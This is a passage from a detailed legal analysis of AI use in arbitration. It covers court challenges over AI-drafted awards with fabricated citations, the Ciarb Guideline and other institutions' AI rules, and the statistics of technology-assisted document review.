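The Quebec award stands out because it contained five plausible references and no genuine ones. A faulty memory might produce a misspelt name or a wrong date, but it is hard to see how it could produce that pattern. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* likewise stresses that the award relied "exclusively" on hallucinated and irrelevant authorities. Courts may be more hesitant to attribute errors to AI when fewer of the references are false. In *FJL v TGO*, where the errors included one non-existent case, Justice Opperman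 made no finding that AI was responsible.

An award with one false citation among ten genuine ones would be harder still. Unless the conclusion depends on the false one, carelessness seems the better explanation, and paragraph 117 of the Quebec judgment suggests the award could stand.

### What LaPaglia alleged

John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's online store. In October 2023 he filed for arbitration with the American Arbitration Association, alleging that Valve's breaches of competition law had made him overpay by an estimated $3,266.72. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected it on 7 January 2025.

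Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court to cancel the award on LaPaglia's behalf. Two of the grounds had nothing to do with AI: Saydah had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent and had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share. The third was that he had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The evidence for it was as follows:

- During a break, Saydah had told the parties that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club.
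- He wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. The hearing had taken ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, and the award came 15 days after the last brief, with Christmas and New Year in between.
- The award contained facts that were not in the record. It described Roblox, a gaming platform, as having succeeded with "horror elements", and said that Sony and Microsoft had partnered on cloud gaming "just last year".
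- A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph. ChatGPT's answer was that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

The last item is nearly worthless as evidence, because ChatGPT has no record of who wrote a paragraph in someone else's document and will produce a plausible answer whether or not there is any basis for one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) called the claim "iffy" partly for this reason. The aviation article shows that Saydah knew how to use ChatGPT, and the holiday timetable shows that he had a reason to hurry, but neither shows whether he used it on this award.

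Morrow called Roblox a children's game with no horror elements, but the award may have been right about it, because Roblox hosts games made by its users and some of the popular ones are horror games. The sentence about Sony is a better clue. The two companies announced such a partnership in May 2019, but the January 2025 award dates it to "last year", so the award probably reproduces an older text. A language model can do that, but so can a person copying from an old web page.

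LaPaglia did not need to know where the facts came from to complain about their use. Deciding a case on facts that the parties never had a chance to answer is equally unfair whether the arbitrator got them from a chatbot, a website or memory. In many countries, a party could challenge the award on the ground that it was unable to present its case, without having to prove anything about software.

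Valve answered that the only purported evidence of AI use was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph in the 27-page award. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration counsel for a brief with AI-fabricated citations, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that did not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy traced the quotation to an annotation printed with the case and reproduced on a legal AI company's website.

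### What the California court decided

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 9 December 2025, without ruling on any of this.

The Federal Arbitration Act sets out grounds for cancelling an award, but does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear an application to cancel one. The application must either raise a question of federal law or involve a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000. LaPaglia's original claim involved federal competition law, but his application to cancel the award raised no federal question. Under a 2022 Supreme Court decision, a judge may look only at the application when deciding whether the court has the power to hear it.

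The remaining issue was whether the amount in dispute exceeded the $75,000 threshold. The award gave LaPaglia nothing, and even with tripled damages he had sought at most $9,800.16. He argued that his lawyers' fees would take the total past the threshold, but the petition gave no estimate of them. In a later brief he called fees of at least $65,200 reasonable, a figure he had taken from Valve's motion. Adding that figure to the damages would have put the total 16 cents over the threshold, but the judge was not persuaded.

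State courts can hear such challenges without these limits, but Valve had already asked a Washington State court in February 2025 to confirm the award. According to Valve, the court did so on 30 June. The award therefore stands, although no judge has found that Saydah wrote it himself.

Legal observers cited in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* considered this the first case about whether AI-assisted drafting amounts to outsourcing the arbitrator's role. A federal court may yet decide that question in a better-funded dispute. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) warns that the challenger would still have to prove that the use of AI amounted to a manifest disregard of the law or led the arbitrator to exceed their authority under the arbitration agreement. LaPaglia's agreement called for "a neutral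 arbitrator" and a written statement of reasons. His lawyer read that as a promise of a human decision, which is close to the first step of the reasoning in the Quebec case.

### Proving AI use when every citation is real

Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how to detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as a hallucination. A challenger must show both that a tool produced part of the award and that the arbitrator adopted it without independent judgment. Five fictitious authorities were evidence of both, but most other evidence helps to show one at most.

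| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious authorities | Nobody checked them | Who reached the decision |
| Facts from outside the record | The arbitrator used another source | Whether that source was AI |
| A chatbot's opinion of the text | Almost nothing | Who wrote it and who decided |
| Analysis of style, or an AI detector | Possibly, who or what wrote the words | Whether the arbitrator decided first and reviewed the draft |
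| Time sheets and dates | The arbitrator had little time to read the file | How the arbitrator used that time |
| Logs of instructions, with saved drafts | The order in which the arbitrator decided and drafted | What the arbitrator thought or read away from the tool |

Even a perfect AI detector would have the same limitation as Russia's linguistic evidence in the Yukos case. The logs are far more useful because they can show whether the arbitrator set out a conclusion with reasons and asked for a clearer draft, or began by uploading a file and asking the AI to decide the case.

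But the challenger does not have the logs, and even if the secrecy of deliberations does not prevent access to them, the vendor may have deleted them by the time anyone asks. LexisNexis recommends that institutions adopt guidance on disclosure and record-keeping for AI use. A party can also request disclosure and record-keeping at the start of a case, before anyone knows who will lose. A request made after the award will look like a search for an excuse to challenge it, even when the request is justified.

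Courts could help by expecting an explanation from the arbitrator once a party has shown serious errors at the centre of an award. The arbitrator would need to explain only how the text was prepared and checked, not how the deliberations went. The Hague court did not hold the Yukos tribunal's silence against it, whereas the Quebec judge made his finding without any explanation from the arbitrator. It is too early to tell which approach other courts will prefer.

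Some mistakes would escape all of this. In the invented Brazilian dispute, the award would cite the engineer's e-mail by its correct exhibit number, and the wrong verb would look like an ordinary misreading. A party that noticed the mistake could prove it in minutes by producing the Portuguese original, but could not show that software had caused it.

### Who paid for the failure

Justice Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Osman and ARIHQ's court win gave them only the chance to start again on a claim that dated from 2021, and the new arbitrator could still dismiss it as late, for better reasons. Santé Québec lost an award in its favour, though the judge identified no fault on its part. It presumably also has to pay the applicants' court costs, since the judge granted the application "with costs". The orders required nothing of the arbitrator, and no vendor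 was involved because no tool had been identified.

Whether the parties could recover their losses from an arbitrator depends on the country. In England, section 29 of the Arbitration Act 1996 protects arbitrators from liability for anything they do or fail to do in carrying out their functions, unless a claimant shows bad faith. Failing to check a chatbot's citations would not meet that test, even if it was very careless. A claimant would need evidence of something worse, such as an arbitrator knowingly signing a decision generated by AI while pretending to have considered the case. An English court that removes an arbitrator for misconduct can still order the arbitrator to repay fees.

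Quebec's protection is narrower. Its Code of Civil Procedure shields arbitrators unless they acted in bad faith or committed an intentional or gross fault, and the Civil Code defines gross fault to include gross carelessness and gross negligence. Issuing an award supported entirely by fictitious authorities is at least plausibly a gross fault. Justice Sheehan did not have to consider this question, and his finding that the breach was significant does not settle it because it concerned the award, not the arbitrator's liability.

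Even a successful claim might not recover the C$1.2 million, because Osman could not easily get it from the arbitrator while a new arbitrator might still order Santé Québec to pay it. A more realistic claim would be for the wasted costs of the first arbitration and of the court case that set aside the award.

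## The Ciarb Guideline: duties for arbitrators and parties

Several arbitration bodies have published guidance for dealing with AI during a case, before a dispute about it reaches a court. The fullest is the *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London. Ciarb launched it in March of that year and updated it in September. The Guideline deals separately with parties and arbitrators, and includes two templates: an agreement for the parties to sign and a procedural order for the tribunal to issue.

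Linklaters' *Charting the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) classes the Ciarb Guideline as soft law, meaning guidance with no binding force of its own. Most of the Guideline's verbs are "encouraged", "may" and "should". But parties and tribunals can adopt it, and its loose wording is then open to dispute.

### Asking about a tool before using it

In article 3.1, Ciarb encourages parties and arbitrators to make "reasonable enquiry" about a tool, so that they understand its technology, function and data "to the best of their ability". In the invented Brazilian dispute, counsel would ask the translation vendor whose model it uses, whether it keeps the uploaded e-mails, and how it tested the tool on Portuguese business correspondence. Ciarb also suggests finding out whether anyone has vetted the tool and what security standards it meets. It gives no advice on what to do if the vendor won't answer.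 Even if the vendor answers every question honestly, the tool could still translate the engineer's "might" as "will".

Under article 3.4, using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility unless the tribunal and the parties expressly agree otherwise in writing, so counsel who file a case invented by a research tool are still responsible for it. The exception could be useful when, for example, two sides have 50,000 minor documents to translate and a human translation would cost more than the documents are worth. They might agree to rely on machine translation and not hold each other responsible for its mistakes.

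Such an agreement would not bind counsel's professional regulator or a court reviewing the award. It is also hard to reconcile with article 8.4, under which an arbitrator "shall assume responsibility for all aspects of an award", with no exception for a written agreement. Ciarb does not explain how articles 3.4 and 8.4 fit together. The sensible reading is that article 3.4 lets the parties relax their own duties, but not the arbitrator's responsibility for the award.

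If the tribunal cannot understand a party's tool, article 4.2 allows it to appoint an AI expert. The parties would normally pay for the expert, which makes this unrealistic in a small case. Article 6.5 deals with allegations that a tool is biased. Ciarb encourages arbitrators to consider the data behind the model, "where available and appropriate", and lets them ask the party using the tool for any bias audits and details of debiasing tools. It also warns that removing all bias may make a model less accurate.

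The party will often have none of this information, since the training data belong to the model developer. An audit would not settle a dispute over one sentence either. Article 6.6 is more useful for such a dispute because it allows arbitrators to check whether the source material is on the record and to ask how the output follows from it. The contractor in the Brazilian dispute could file the Portuguese e-mail beside its translation, and nobody would need to argue about training data. Audits are more valuable when people cannot compare every output with its source, for example when software ranks several hundred thousand files.

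### When parties have to disclose their use of AI

Under article 7.1 of the Ciarb Guideline, disclosure of AI use "may be required" where the AI may affect the evidence or the outcome, or where a party delegates an express duty that it owes to the arbitrators or another party. The tribunal has to impose the requirement, after consulting the parties. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* therefore overstates the Guideline when it describes disclosure as required where AI may affect the evidence or the outcome. The tribunal can decide which kinds of AI to include, who must receive the information and by when, and it can extend the disclosure duty to witnesses and party-appointed experts. Once imposed, the duty continues for the rest of the case unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

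Article 4.5 bars arbitrators from regulating private use of AI as long as that use doesn't interfere with the proceedings or their integrity and the local courts generally allow it in litigation. Counsel who rehearse a cross-examination with a chatbot, for example, would not have to tell anyone. Document review is harder to classify because, although it happens privately in counsel's office, the software's ranking can determine which documents the other side and the tribunal see.

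The phrase "impact on the outcome" is little help in deciding which uses of AI to disclose, since counsel do almost everything in the hope of affecting the outcome. A tribunal would do better to list the uses it wants disclosed. In the Brazilian case, the list might include machine translations of exhibits, AI-generated calculations, and software that selects documents for production to the other side. It could leave out spelling tools and private research, provided counsel check every authority they file.

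Requiring disclosure of every use of AI would be a mistake. According to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Setting Standards*, 90% of respondents to the Queen Mary survey expected to use AI for research, data analytics and document review. If they all had to report every use, tribunals would receive many routine notices and might overlook the few that mattered. Each notice would also give the other side something to argue about.

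If a party ignores a disclosure order, the arbitrator may investigate and hear both sides. The tribunal should then assess the effect on the proceedings. It may order the party to pay costs, or it may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing information would have hurt that party. An adverse inference makes sense if a party hid how it had produced a photograph or a calculation, but a modest costs order would be enough if counsel forgot to mention an accurate translation tool.

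### How much help an arbitrator may accept

The articles for arbitrators are harder to reconcile. Article 8.1 allows them to consider using AI to improve efficiency and even "the quality of the arbitrators' decision-making". Under article 8.3, they should verify what it produces, do their own research and treat its output as support. But under article 8.2, they should also avoid delegating legal analysis, research or the interpretation of facts to AI "if such use could influence procedural or substantive decisions".

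Taken literally, that sentence would forbid most of what article 8.1 allows, leaving little except formatting and scheduling. An arbitrator researches the law to decide the case, so useful research can always influence a decision, as can any tool that improves the quality of decision-making.

One way to resolve this difficulty is to read "delegating" narrowly. An arbitrator who asks a tool to find cases on contractual notice, then reads those cases, has used the tool for research without delegating the research to it. Accepting the tool's account of the cases without reading them would be delegation. On this reading, article 8.3 sets out the checking that keeps permitted support from becoming delegation. Another part of article 8.2 fits this reading, because it permits AI to help process submitted information if the arbitrator's judgement stays independent. Article 2.4 fits too, because Ciarb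 says there that using AI to search the parties' documents for evidence is probably far less risky than using it to decide an issue.

This works better for searches than for summaries. An arbitrator can check every sentence in a summary against its source and still miss whatever the summary left out. Ciarb acknowledges the problem in article 2.5, which refers to the arbitrators' obligation to consider all the arguments and exhibits, not just a selection made by a tool. If a summary of the Brazilian file omitted the engineer's e-mail, checking the summary line by line would not reveal the omission. To find the e-mail, the arbitrator would have to read the parties' submissions and search the file separately.

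A losing party would still be tempted by the literal reading, because it would only have to argue that AI *could* have influenced a decision, which is difficult to disprove. The Guideline alone would not be enough to annul an award, but the argument would be stronger if the parties had adopted the text. A tribunal that intends to use AI should therefore state in its procedural order which searches or summaries are acceptable and how the arbitrators will check them.

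Article 8.4 leaves the arbitrator responsible for the whole award, but this doesn't mean liability to pay compensation, and Ciarb sets no penalty for breaching the article. A party that breaks the tribunal's AI rules can lose money or suffer an adverse inference, whereas arbitrators who ignore article 8 face only any consequences that the law or the institution provides. After the Quebec award in ARIHQ, the burden of arbitrating again fell on the parties.

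### One party's power to block a tool

Article 9.1 encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using any AI tool. If the parties disagree, the arbitrators should refrain from using it, so one party's objection is enough, even without a reason. If both parties agree, the arbitrators still have to decide whether using the tool is wise.

The parties' power to object is limited. Ciarb only encourages arbitrators to consult them, so an arbitrator could use a tool without asking. An objection also covers only "the specified AI Tool", so the tribunal can propose another.

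Under article 9.2, arbitrators should also consult each other about their use of AI. That goes further than the English judgment in *P v Q*, which did not require co-arbitrators to monitor how an experienced chairman used a secretary. A chairman who drafts with a chatbot, for example, should tell the other two arbitrators.

Parties who sign Ciarb's template agreement may unknowingly give up their power to veto the tribunal's use of AI. Clause 10 lets the tribunal use any AI tools it considers appropriate, provided that it discloses them in advance, verifies the output and makes the decision itself. The veto in Article 9.1 of the Guideline is subject to what the parties have agreed, so clause 10 probably replaces it. An objecting party could argue that clause 11.2 restores the veto, because under that clause the Guideline prevails if it conflicts with the agreement, but this argument seems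 weak. Parties who want to keep the veto can write it into clause 10.

The same clause is also too broad to be practical. Ciarb defines an AI tool as anything that incorporates "some form of AI", and the tribunal must disclose every such tool before using it. That could include a grammar checker, a search engine or an e-mail filter, so an arbitrator who agreed to this wording could breach it just by using ordinary software. A short list of tools that need disclosure would be much safer.

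### Asking permission to summarise 4,000 pages

Suppose the tribunal in the Brazilian dispute has adopted the long form of Ciarb's procedural order. The parties have filed 4,000 pages, and the president wants an AI tool to summarise them for the three arbitrators.

The order has a special procedure for "High Risk AI Use". This includes any use with the potential for "a non-human influence on the award", even if it doesn't increase the risk of annulment. A summary that the arbitrators read before deciding seems to qualify. The tribunal could have put summaries on the order's list of exempt uses, but Ciarb's template leaves that list blank and in this example nobody filled it in. The procedure then runs like this, assuming that a party wants a hearing and everyone is free a week after the comments are due:

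| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tribunal serves a written notice that names the tool and describes the proposed summary |
| 14 | Last day for the parties to comment or request a hearing |
| 21 | The tribunal holds the hearing by telephone or video |
| 35 | Last day for the tribunal to issue a written decision to go ahead |

The decision must explain how the tribunal will remove or reduce the risks the parties identified. In this case, the arbitrators might promise to check every statement against the file and read the disputed correspondence themselves. If they have not issued a decision by day 35, they must not use the tool.

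Five weeks is an estimate, because the order requires a hearing at the earliest feasible date but sets no limit. If the parties could meet on day 14, the decision would be due by day 28. If it took three weeks to find a date, the decision would be due by day 49.

The order gives the tribunal no deadline if nobody asks for a hearing, because the tribunal's 14 days run from the hearing. Presumably the tribunal can decide once the comment period ends, but the order also says that its deadlines "shall be strictly enforced", so it would be better to add a deadline for this situation.

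The order is also unclear about what happens if a party objects. It lets the tribunal confirm its plan after hearing the parties, which suggests that an objection is not a veto. But it also tells the tribunal to be guided by the Guideline, and under article 9.1 the tribunal should drop a tool if the parties disagree about it. A tribunal that went ahead could rely on the order's specific procedure, but a summary is hardly worth the risk that the objecting party would complain to a court if it lost.

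#### How much time the summary saves

Charles Russell Speechlys report that 54% of the survey's respondents named saving time as the biggest driver of AI use. Any time the summary saves depends on what it replaces. An arbitrator who reads 40 pages an hour would need 100 hours to read the file. Each arbitrator who skipped it would save about two and a half working weeks, but would abandon the independent review that makes the use of AI acceptable.

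The legitimate saving comes from not having to write the summary. Suppose a secretary would need 40 hours to write one, and the AI version contains 400 references to the file. If checking each reference takes three minutes, checking them all takes 20 hours, so the tool saves 20 hours.

A contested request could easily use up those hours. If each side spends eight hours on written comments, that takes 16 hours. A one-hour hearing with three arbitrators and two lawyers for each side adds seven, and the decision might take four. The total is 27 hours, seven more than the summary saved. If nobody objects, the notice might take an hour to prepare, and the tribunal keeps most of the time saved. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a tribunal should withdraw a request for an ordinary summary as soon as a party seriously objects.

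The five weeks need not delay the award. The arbitrators can read the file while they wait, and they could have served the notice while the parties were still exchanging submissions. It would be better still to settle the question at the first case management conference and put acceptable summaries on the exempt list.

Short cases leave much less time. Under the 2026 fast-track procedure of KCAB International, the international arm of the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board, the tribunal normally has three months from its formation to make the award. A five-week procedure would take more than a third of that. The tribunal must also submit its draft award within 15 days of the hearing or the last submissions, whichever is later. If it proposed an AI summary only at that point, the draft would be due a day after the parties' comments.

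Under Ciarb's order, parties do not need advance permission for their own high-risk uses, but they must promptly disclose the tool, the document and any passages that generative AI drafted, and certify that no confidential information reached an unauthorised party. If the document is a submission, the other side then has seven days to comment, followed by seven days for a reply. The stricter rule for tribunals makes sense because an opponent can challenge a bad summary in a party's brief but will probably never see one that the tribunal's president uses.

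### Where the other texts differ

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a Californian non-profit, published its AI guidelines in 2024. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm published its *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* in October 2024, for cases under its rules. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) issued a four-page note in April 2025. CIETAC, a major Chinese arbitration commission, adopted provisional guidelines in July 2025, which Clifford Chance summarises in *CIETAC Issues APAC's First Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025). The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) wrote its *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* for administrators, lawyers and "neutrals", a term that includes arbitrators.

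All of them leave decisions with human arbitrators. They differ more on what arbitrators should tell the parties about their own use of AI.

| Text | What arbitrators should tell the parties |
|---|---|
| SVAMC, 2024 | Depends on the circumstances |
| SCC Arbitration Institute, 2024 | Encouraged to disclose AI used to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law |
| Ciarb, 2025 | Encouraged to consult first; should drop the tool if the parties disagree |
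| VIAC, 2025 | May inform the parties if the arbitrators consider it relevant and necessary |
| AAA-ICDR, 2025 | Should explain the ways in which AI informs their process |
| CIETAC, 2025 | Should invite the parties' views on AI where necessary |
| KCAB International, 2026 | Encouraged to discuss AI use by parties and arbitrators |

SVAMC's 2023 draft included an option that would have made disclosure mandatory, according to the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Guidelines and Considerations for Arbitrators* (2024). Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Draft to Published Version* describes extensive debate over disclosure, including at two panels in Paris in March 2024. VIAC gives arbitrators the most freedom not to disclose. Its note would allow a tribunal to summarise the Brazilian file with AI without telling anyone, as long as the arbitrators kept control of the decision and protected confidentiality.

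CIETAC is stricter than Ciarb about writing the award. According to Clifford Chance, it requires the tribunal to draft the reasoning and conclusions itself. An arbitrator who reaches a reasoned decision and then asks AI to turn detailed notes into prose might comply with Ciarb's text but not with CIETAC's. The SCC forbids delegating the decision "or the reasoning leading to it", but it is less clear whether an arbitrator who supplies the reasons may use AI to help with the wording.

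The institutions also differ on supplying AI tools. CIETAC encourages parties and tribunals to use its own digital platform, which includes AI transcription. VIAC neither provides nor endorses any AI tool, tells arbitrators and parties to do their own due diligence, and accepts no liability for their AI-related breaches. CIETAC can therefore vet one transcription service for all its cases, while each VIAC tribunal may have to do its own vetting.

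### Which texts are binding

Only the Korean text is part of an institution's arbitration rules. Article 3.1 makes those rules part of the arbitration agreement when the parties choose KCAB International. But article 16.5 only encourages the tribunal to discuss AI with the parties, so an arbitrator who never raised the subject would probably not have breached it. Article 16.3 has more force, because it lets the tribunal allocate costs and draw adverse inferences to protect the integrity of the case. It would apply to a party that filed fabricated evidence, although it does not mention AI.

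The other texts are not binding on their own. The SCC Arbitration Institute warns in *SCC policies & guides* against treating its policies as additional arbitration rules. CIETAC keeps its guidelines separate from its rules. VIAC expects the arbitrators and parties to agree to its note if they want it to apply. SVAMC, like Ciarb, provides wording that a tribunal can put in a procedural order.

The effect of a text depends on how the parties and the tribunal adopt it. If the parties sign Ciarb's template agreement and the tribunal secretly uses AI, the tribunal has departed from the agreed procedure, which is a possible ground for setting the award aside. HFW's *New CIArb guidelines on the use of AI in arbitration* also warns that using AI contrary to an agreement that limits it could lead to due process challenges.

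A procedural order is less secure because the tribunal that wrote it can amend or cancel it, as Ciarb's template expressly allows. The template order also requires participants only to "be guided by" the Guideline, not to comply with it. Parties who care about a particular limit on the arbitrators should put it in their own agreement. They should keep these limits few, because each one gives the eventual loser another possible breach to look for.

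### Reaching vendors and outsourced operators

None of these texts gives a tribunal direct power over a software vendor. Vendors have not agreed to arbitrate, and most have no reason to know that a particular case exists.

The SCC's guide comes closest to a design requirement. It says that AI systems should have technical means to mark and detect AI-generated or manipulated content. But the SCC addresses the guide to arbitrators and other participants, who usually cannot add such a feature to a commercial product and can only choose one that already has it.

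AAA-ICDR gives more useful guidance on vendors. It tells administrators to select them carefully and assess them continuously. It also tells arbitrators not to rely too heavily on one vendor's outputs and to confirm that outside tools meet security standards. These duties still fall on the vendor's customers. VIAC mentions third parties such as experts and court reporters, but only to suggest that arbitrators help them understand and use AI where necessary.

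Replacing a person with software can remove a duty of confidentiality. Article 59.3 of the Korean rules lists interpreters and translators among those who owe this duty, along with arbitrators, parties and lawyers, but it does not list software vendors or document review companies. If the contractor used a translation program instead of a translator, it would need a contract with the vendor to impose the duty.

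Ciarb's template agreement has a similar omission. It requires each party to ensure that its representatives and experts accept and comply with its terms, but a document review company is probably neither a representative nor an expert. Adding "service providers" to that clause would extend the duty to cover the companies a party hires, although the party might still struggle to get a large software vendor to sign.

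Suppose the tribunal in the Brazilian case orders the contractor to reveal which version of the translation tool it used and whether anyone had audited it for bias. The contractor asks its lawyers, who ask the review company, which asks the vendor. The vendor refuses because it considers the audit a trade secret. The tribunal can exclude the translation or order the contractor to pay costs, but it cannot order the vendor to pay them. The contractor can pass those costs on only if a contract along the chain required disclosure of the information.

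So the time to ask for cooperation is before signing the contract. To meet the duties in Ciarb's templates and article 6.5, counsel would want the vendor or review company to promise to:

- identify the version of the tool and report any change during the case;
- keep the instructions and outputs until the time for challenging the award has passed;
- supply existing test results and bias audits if the tribunal requests them;
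- name every company that receives the case data;
- report errors discovered later, so that counsel can correct what they have filed.

Keeping the original output is especially important. Under the template agreement, the tribunal can require a party to help reproduce an AI result by disclosing its prompts, the instructions given to the tool. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. A new translation with the correct verb would therefore not prove that the original translation was correct.

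A big law firm may be able to negotiate these terms, but an arbitrator with an ordinary subscription usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract or choose another tool.

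## Outsourced document review: counsel, the review company and the software

Counsel who have half a million files to search often hire a review company. The company supplies the staff and runs software that it licenses from a vendor, so three businesses may have helped select the documents before the other side or the tribunal sees any of them.

### From the client's mailboxes to the other side

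An English judge, Matthews (2016), in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, gave a clear description of technology-assisted review, drawing on a solicitor's witness statement. With the cut-off and the last check spelled out, it runs like this:

1. **Collection.** Counsel choose whose files to search and for which dates. The review company copies the files and removes duplicates, which in *Pyrrho* reduced 17.6 million files to 3.1 million. Someone has to look separately at files with too little text for the software to judge, such as photographs.
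2. **Coding a sample.** A lawyer marks a representative sample as relevant or irrelevant. In *Pyrrho* the plan was for 1,600 to 1,800 documents. Matthews recommended giving the whole sample to one senior lawyer who has mastered the issues, because the software will copy any inconsistency.
3. **Ranking.** The software scores every file. Lawyers then read test batches without seeing the scores, and a senior reviewer feeds the justified corrections back into the system. The solicitor in *Pyrrho* expected 8 to 12 batches. Some newer systems learn from every decision as the review goes along.
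4. **Cut-off.** Counsel decide how far down the ranking people will read. The files below that point are the discards.
5. **Sampling the discards.** Lawyers read a random sample of the discards to estimate how many relevant documents the review has missed.
6. **Production.** Counsel remove privileged documents, such as legal advice, and send the other side what it is entitled to receive.

Document production is usually narrower in arbitration than in court. Under a draft of The Sedona Conference's *Principles for International Arbitration* (2025), parties should exchange only documents that are relevant, material to the outcome and not duplicates. But counsel also search the client's files for evidence to support their own case, and no outsider checks that search.

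The division of labour varies, but a typical one looks like this:

| Step | Who designs it | Who runs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Counsel and the client | Review company | Counsel |
| Coding a sample | Counsel | Senior lawyer on the case | A second lawyer |
| Ranking | Vendor; the review company adjusts the settings | Review company | Review company, with counsel settling disagreements |
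| Cut-off | Counsel, from options the company prepares | Review company | Counsel, using the sample of discards |
| Sampling the discards | Review company | Lawyers who know the case | Counsel |
| Production | Counsel | Review company | Counsel |

Counsel can delegate most of the work, but they must keep control of the relevance criteria, the privilege decisions and the stopping point. In the invented Brazilian dispute, instructions to look for "notices of delay" could lead a careful reviewer to reject the engineer's e-mail, which said only that the steel might be late. Writing instructions broad enough to catch that e-mail requires knowledge of the legal argument.

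Privilege also depends on law that a reviewer may not know. Advice from a company's in-house lawyer, for example, is privileged in England but not in every European country. Software has been less effective at finding privileged documents than relevant ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), and many lawyers still check for privilege one document at a time. That caution makes sense because counsel can produce a missed relevant document later, but an opponent who has read a privileged document will still know what it says.

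### Working out what the review missed

Suppose the contractor in the Brazilian case has 500,000 files. The software puts 440,000 of them below the cut-off. People read the other 60,000 and find 19,800 relevant documents. Lawyers then read a random sample of 2,000 files from below the cut-off and find 10 more.

Ten in 2,000 is 0.5%, and 0.5% of 440,000 is 2,200, so the review probably missed about 2,200 relevant documents. It found 19,800 of the estimated 22,000, which is a recall of 90%. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant, in this case 19,800 out of 60,000, or 33%.

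The recall figure rests on ten documents, each representing 220 unread ones, so chance can affect it considerably. The standard measure of this uncertainty is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples. For 10 in 2,000, the exact binomial method gives an interval of 0.24% to 0.92%.

| | Best estimate | If the misses are few | If the misses are many |
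|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant share of the discards | 0.5% | 0.24% | 0.92% |
| Relevant documents missed | 2,200 | about 1,060 | about 4,040 |
| Recall | 90% | 95% | 83% |

"About 90%" therefore means somewhere between 83% and 95%. If the lawyers read another 6,000 discards and found the same share relevant, the range would narrow to roughly 87% to 93%. Reading them would take 120 hours at 50 documents an hour.

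The interval accounts only for chance in which documents were sampled. It assumes that the lawyers judged every document correctly, and if they overlooked five relevant documents in the sample, the estimate should have been 86%. It also leaves out everything that counsel removed before the ranking. If a keyword search in English had already excluded the engineer's Portuguese mailbox, recall could be 90% for the ranked documents but lower once the mailbox was included.

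An overall recall figure can also hide poor recall for one group of documents. Suppose 2,000 of the 22,000 relevant documents are in Portuguese. If the software found 19,000 of the 20,000 others but only 800 of the Portuguese ones, overall recall would still be 90%, while recall for the Portuguese documents would be 40%.

Counsel would have a good chance of noticing this if they read the ten missed documents themselves, because more than half of all the missed documents would be in Portuguese. Reading the ten is probably the best use of an hour in the whole review. If all ten are routine meeting invitations, 90% recall is enough, but if one is a message from the site engineer about steel, counsel should search for similar messages, even if recall is 97%.

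Counsel should decide whether the result is good enough, after telling the client what more work would cost. Reading all 440,000 discards would take 8,800 hours, or four hours for each relevant document found. Reading a little further down the ranking would cost much less per relevant document, because the documents most likely to be relevant come first. The review company can calculate these costs but shouldn't make the decision, because it earns more by continuing if it charges by the document and more by stopping if its fee is fixed. If the other side objects to the result, the tribunal has to decide.

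A fixed recall target is a poor substitute for this judgment. Researchers who screen studies for systematic reviews have the same problem, and *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that a target can force people to keep screening when more evidence would not change the answer. It proposes stopping when there is enough evidence for the decision at hand. That is harder for lawyers to measure, but it is closer to what a tribunal needs.

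### When a language model does the reviewing

A language model works from a written prompt instead of a coded sample. *Beyond the Bar*, a paper on an early test of GPT-4 co-written by the software vendor Relativity, compares this prompt to the protocol that lawyers already write for human reviewers. A human reviewer may ask what a vague instruction means, but a model may produce 500,000 answers from it before anyone clarifies it.

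In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two Relativity products on 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. The language-model tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while an older machine-learning product, working with a team of 24 reviewers, found 64%. In *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on the study, Neil Cameron predicted that vendors would all have the figures on their slides within days.

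Four months later Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two percentages measured different jobs. In the older process, a document counted only if the software selected it *and* a junior contract lawyer agreed that it was relevant. The language model's selections counted without anyone's agreement. Once both products followed the same rule, the language model's lead disappeared:

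| Who has the last word | Recall of the language model | Recall of the older software |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

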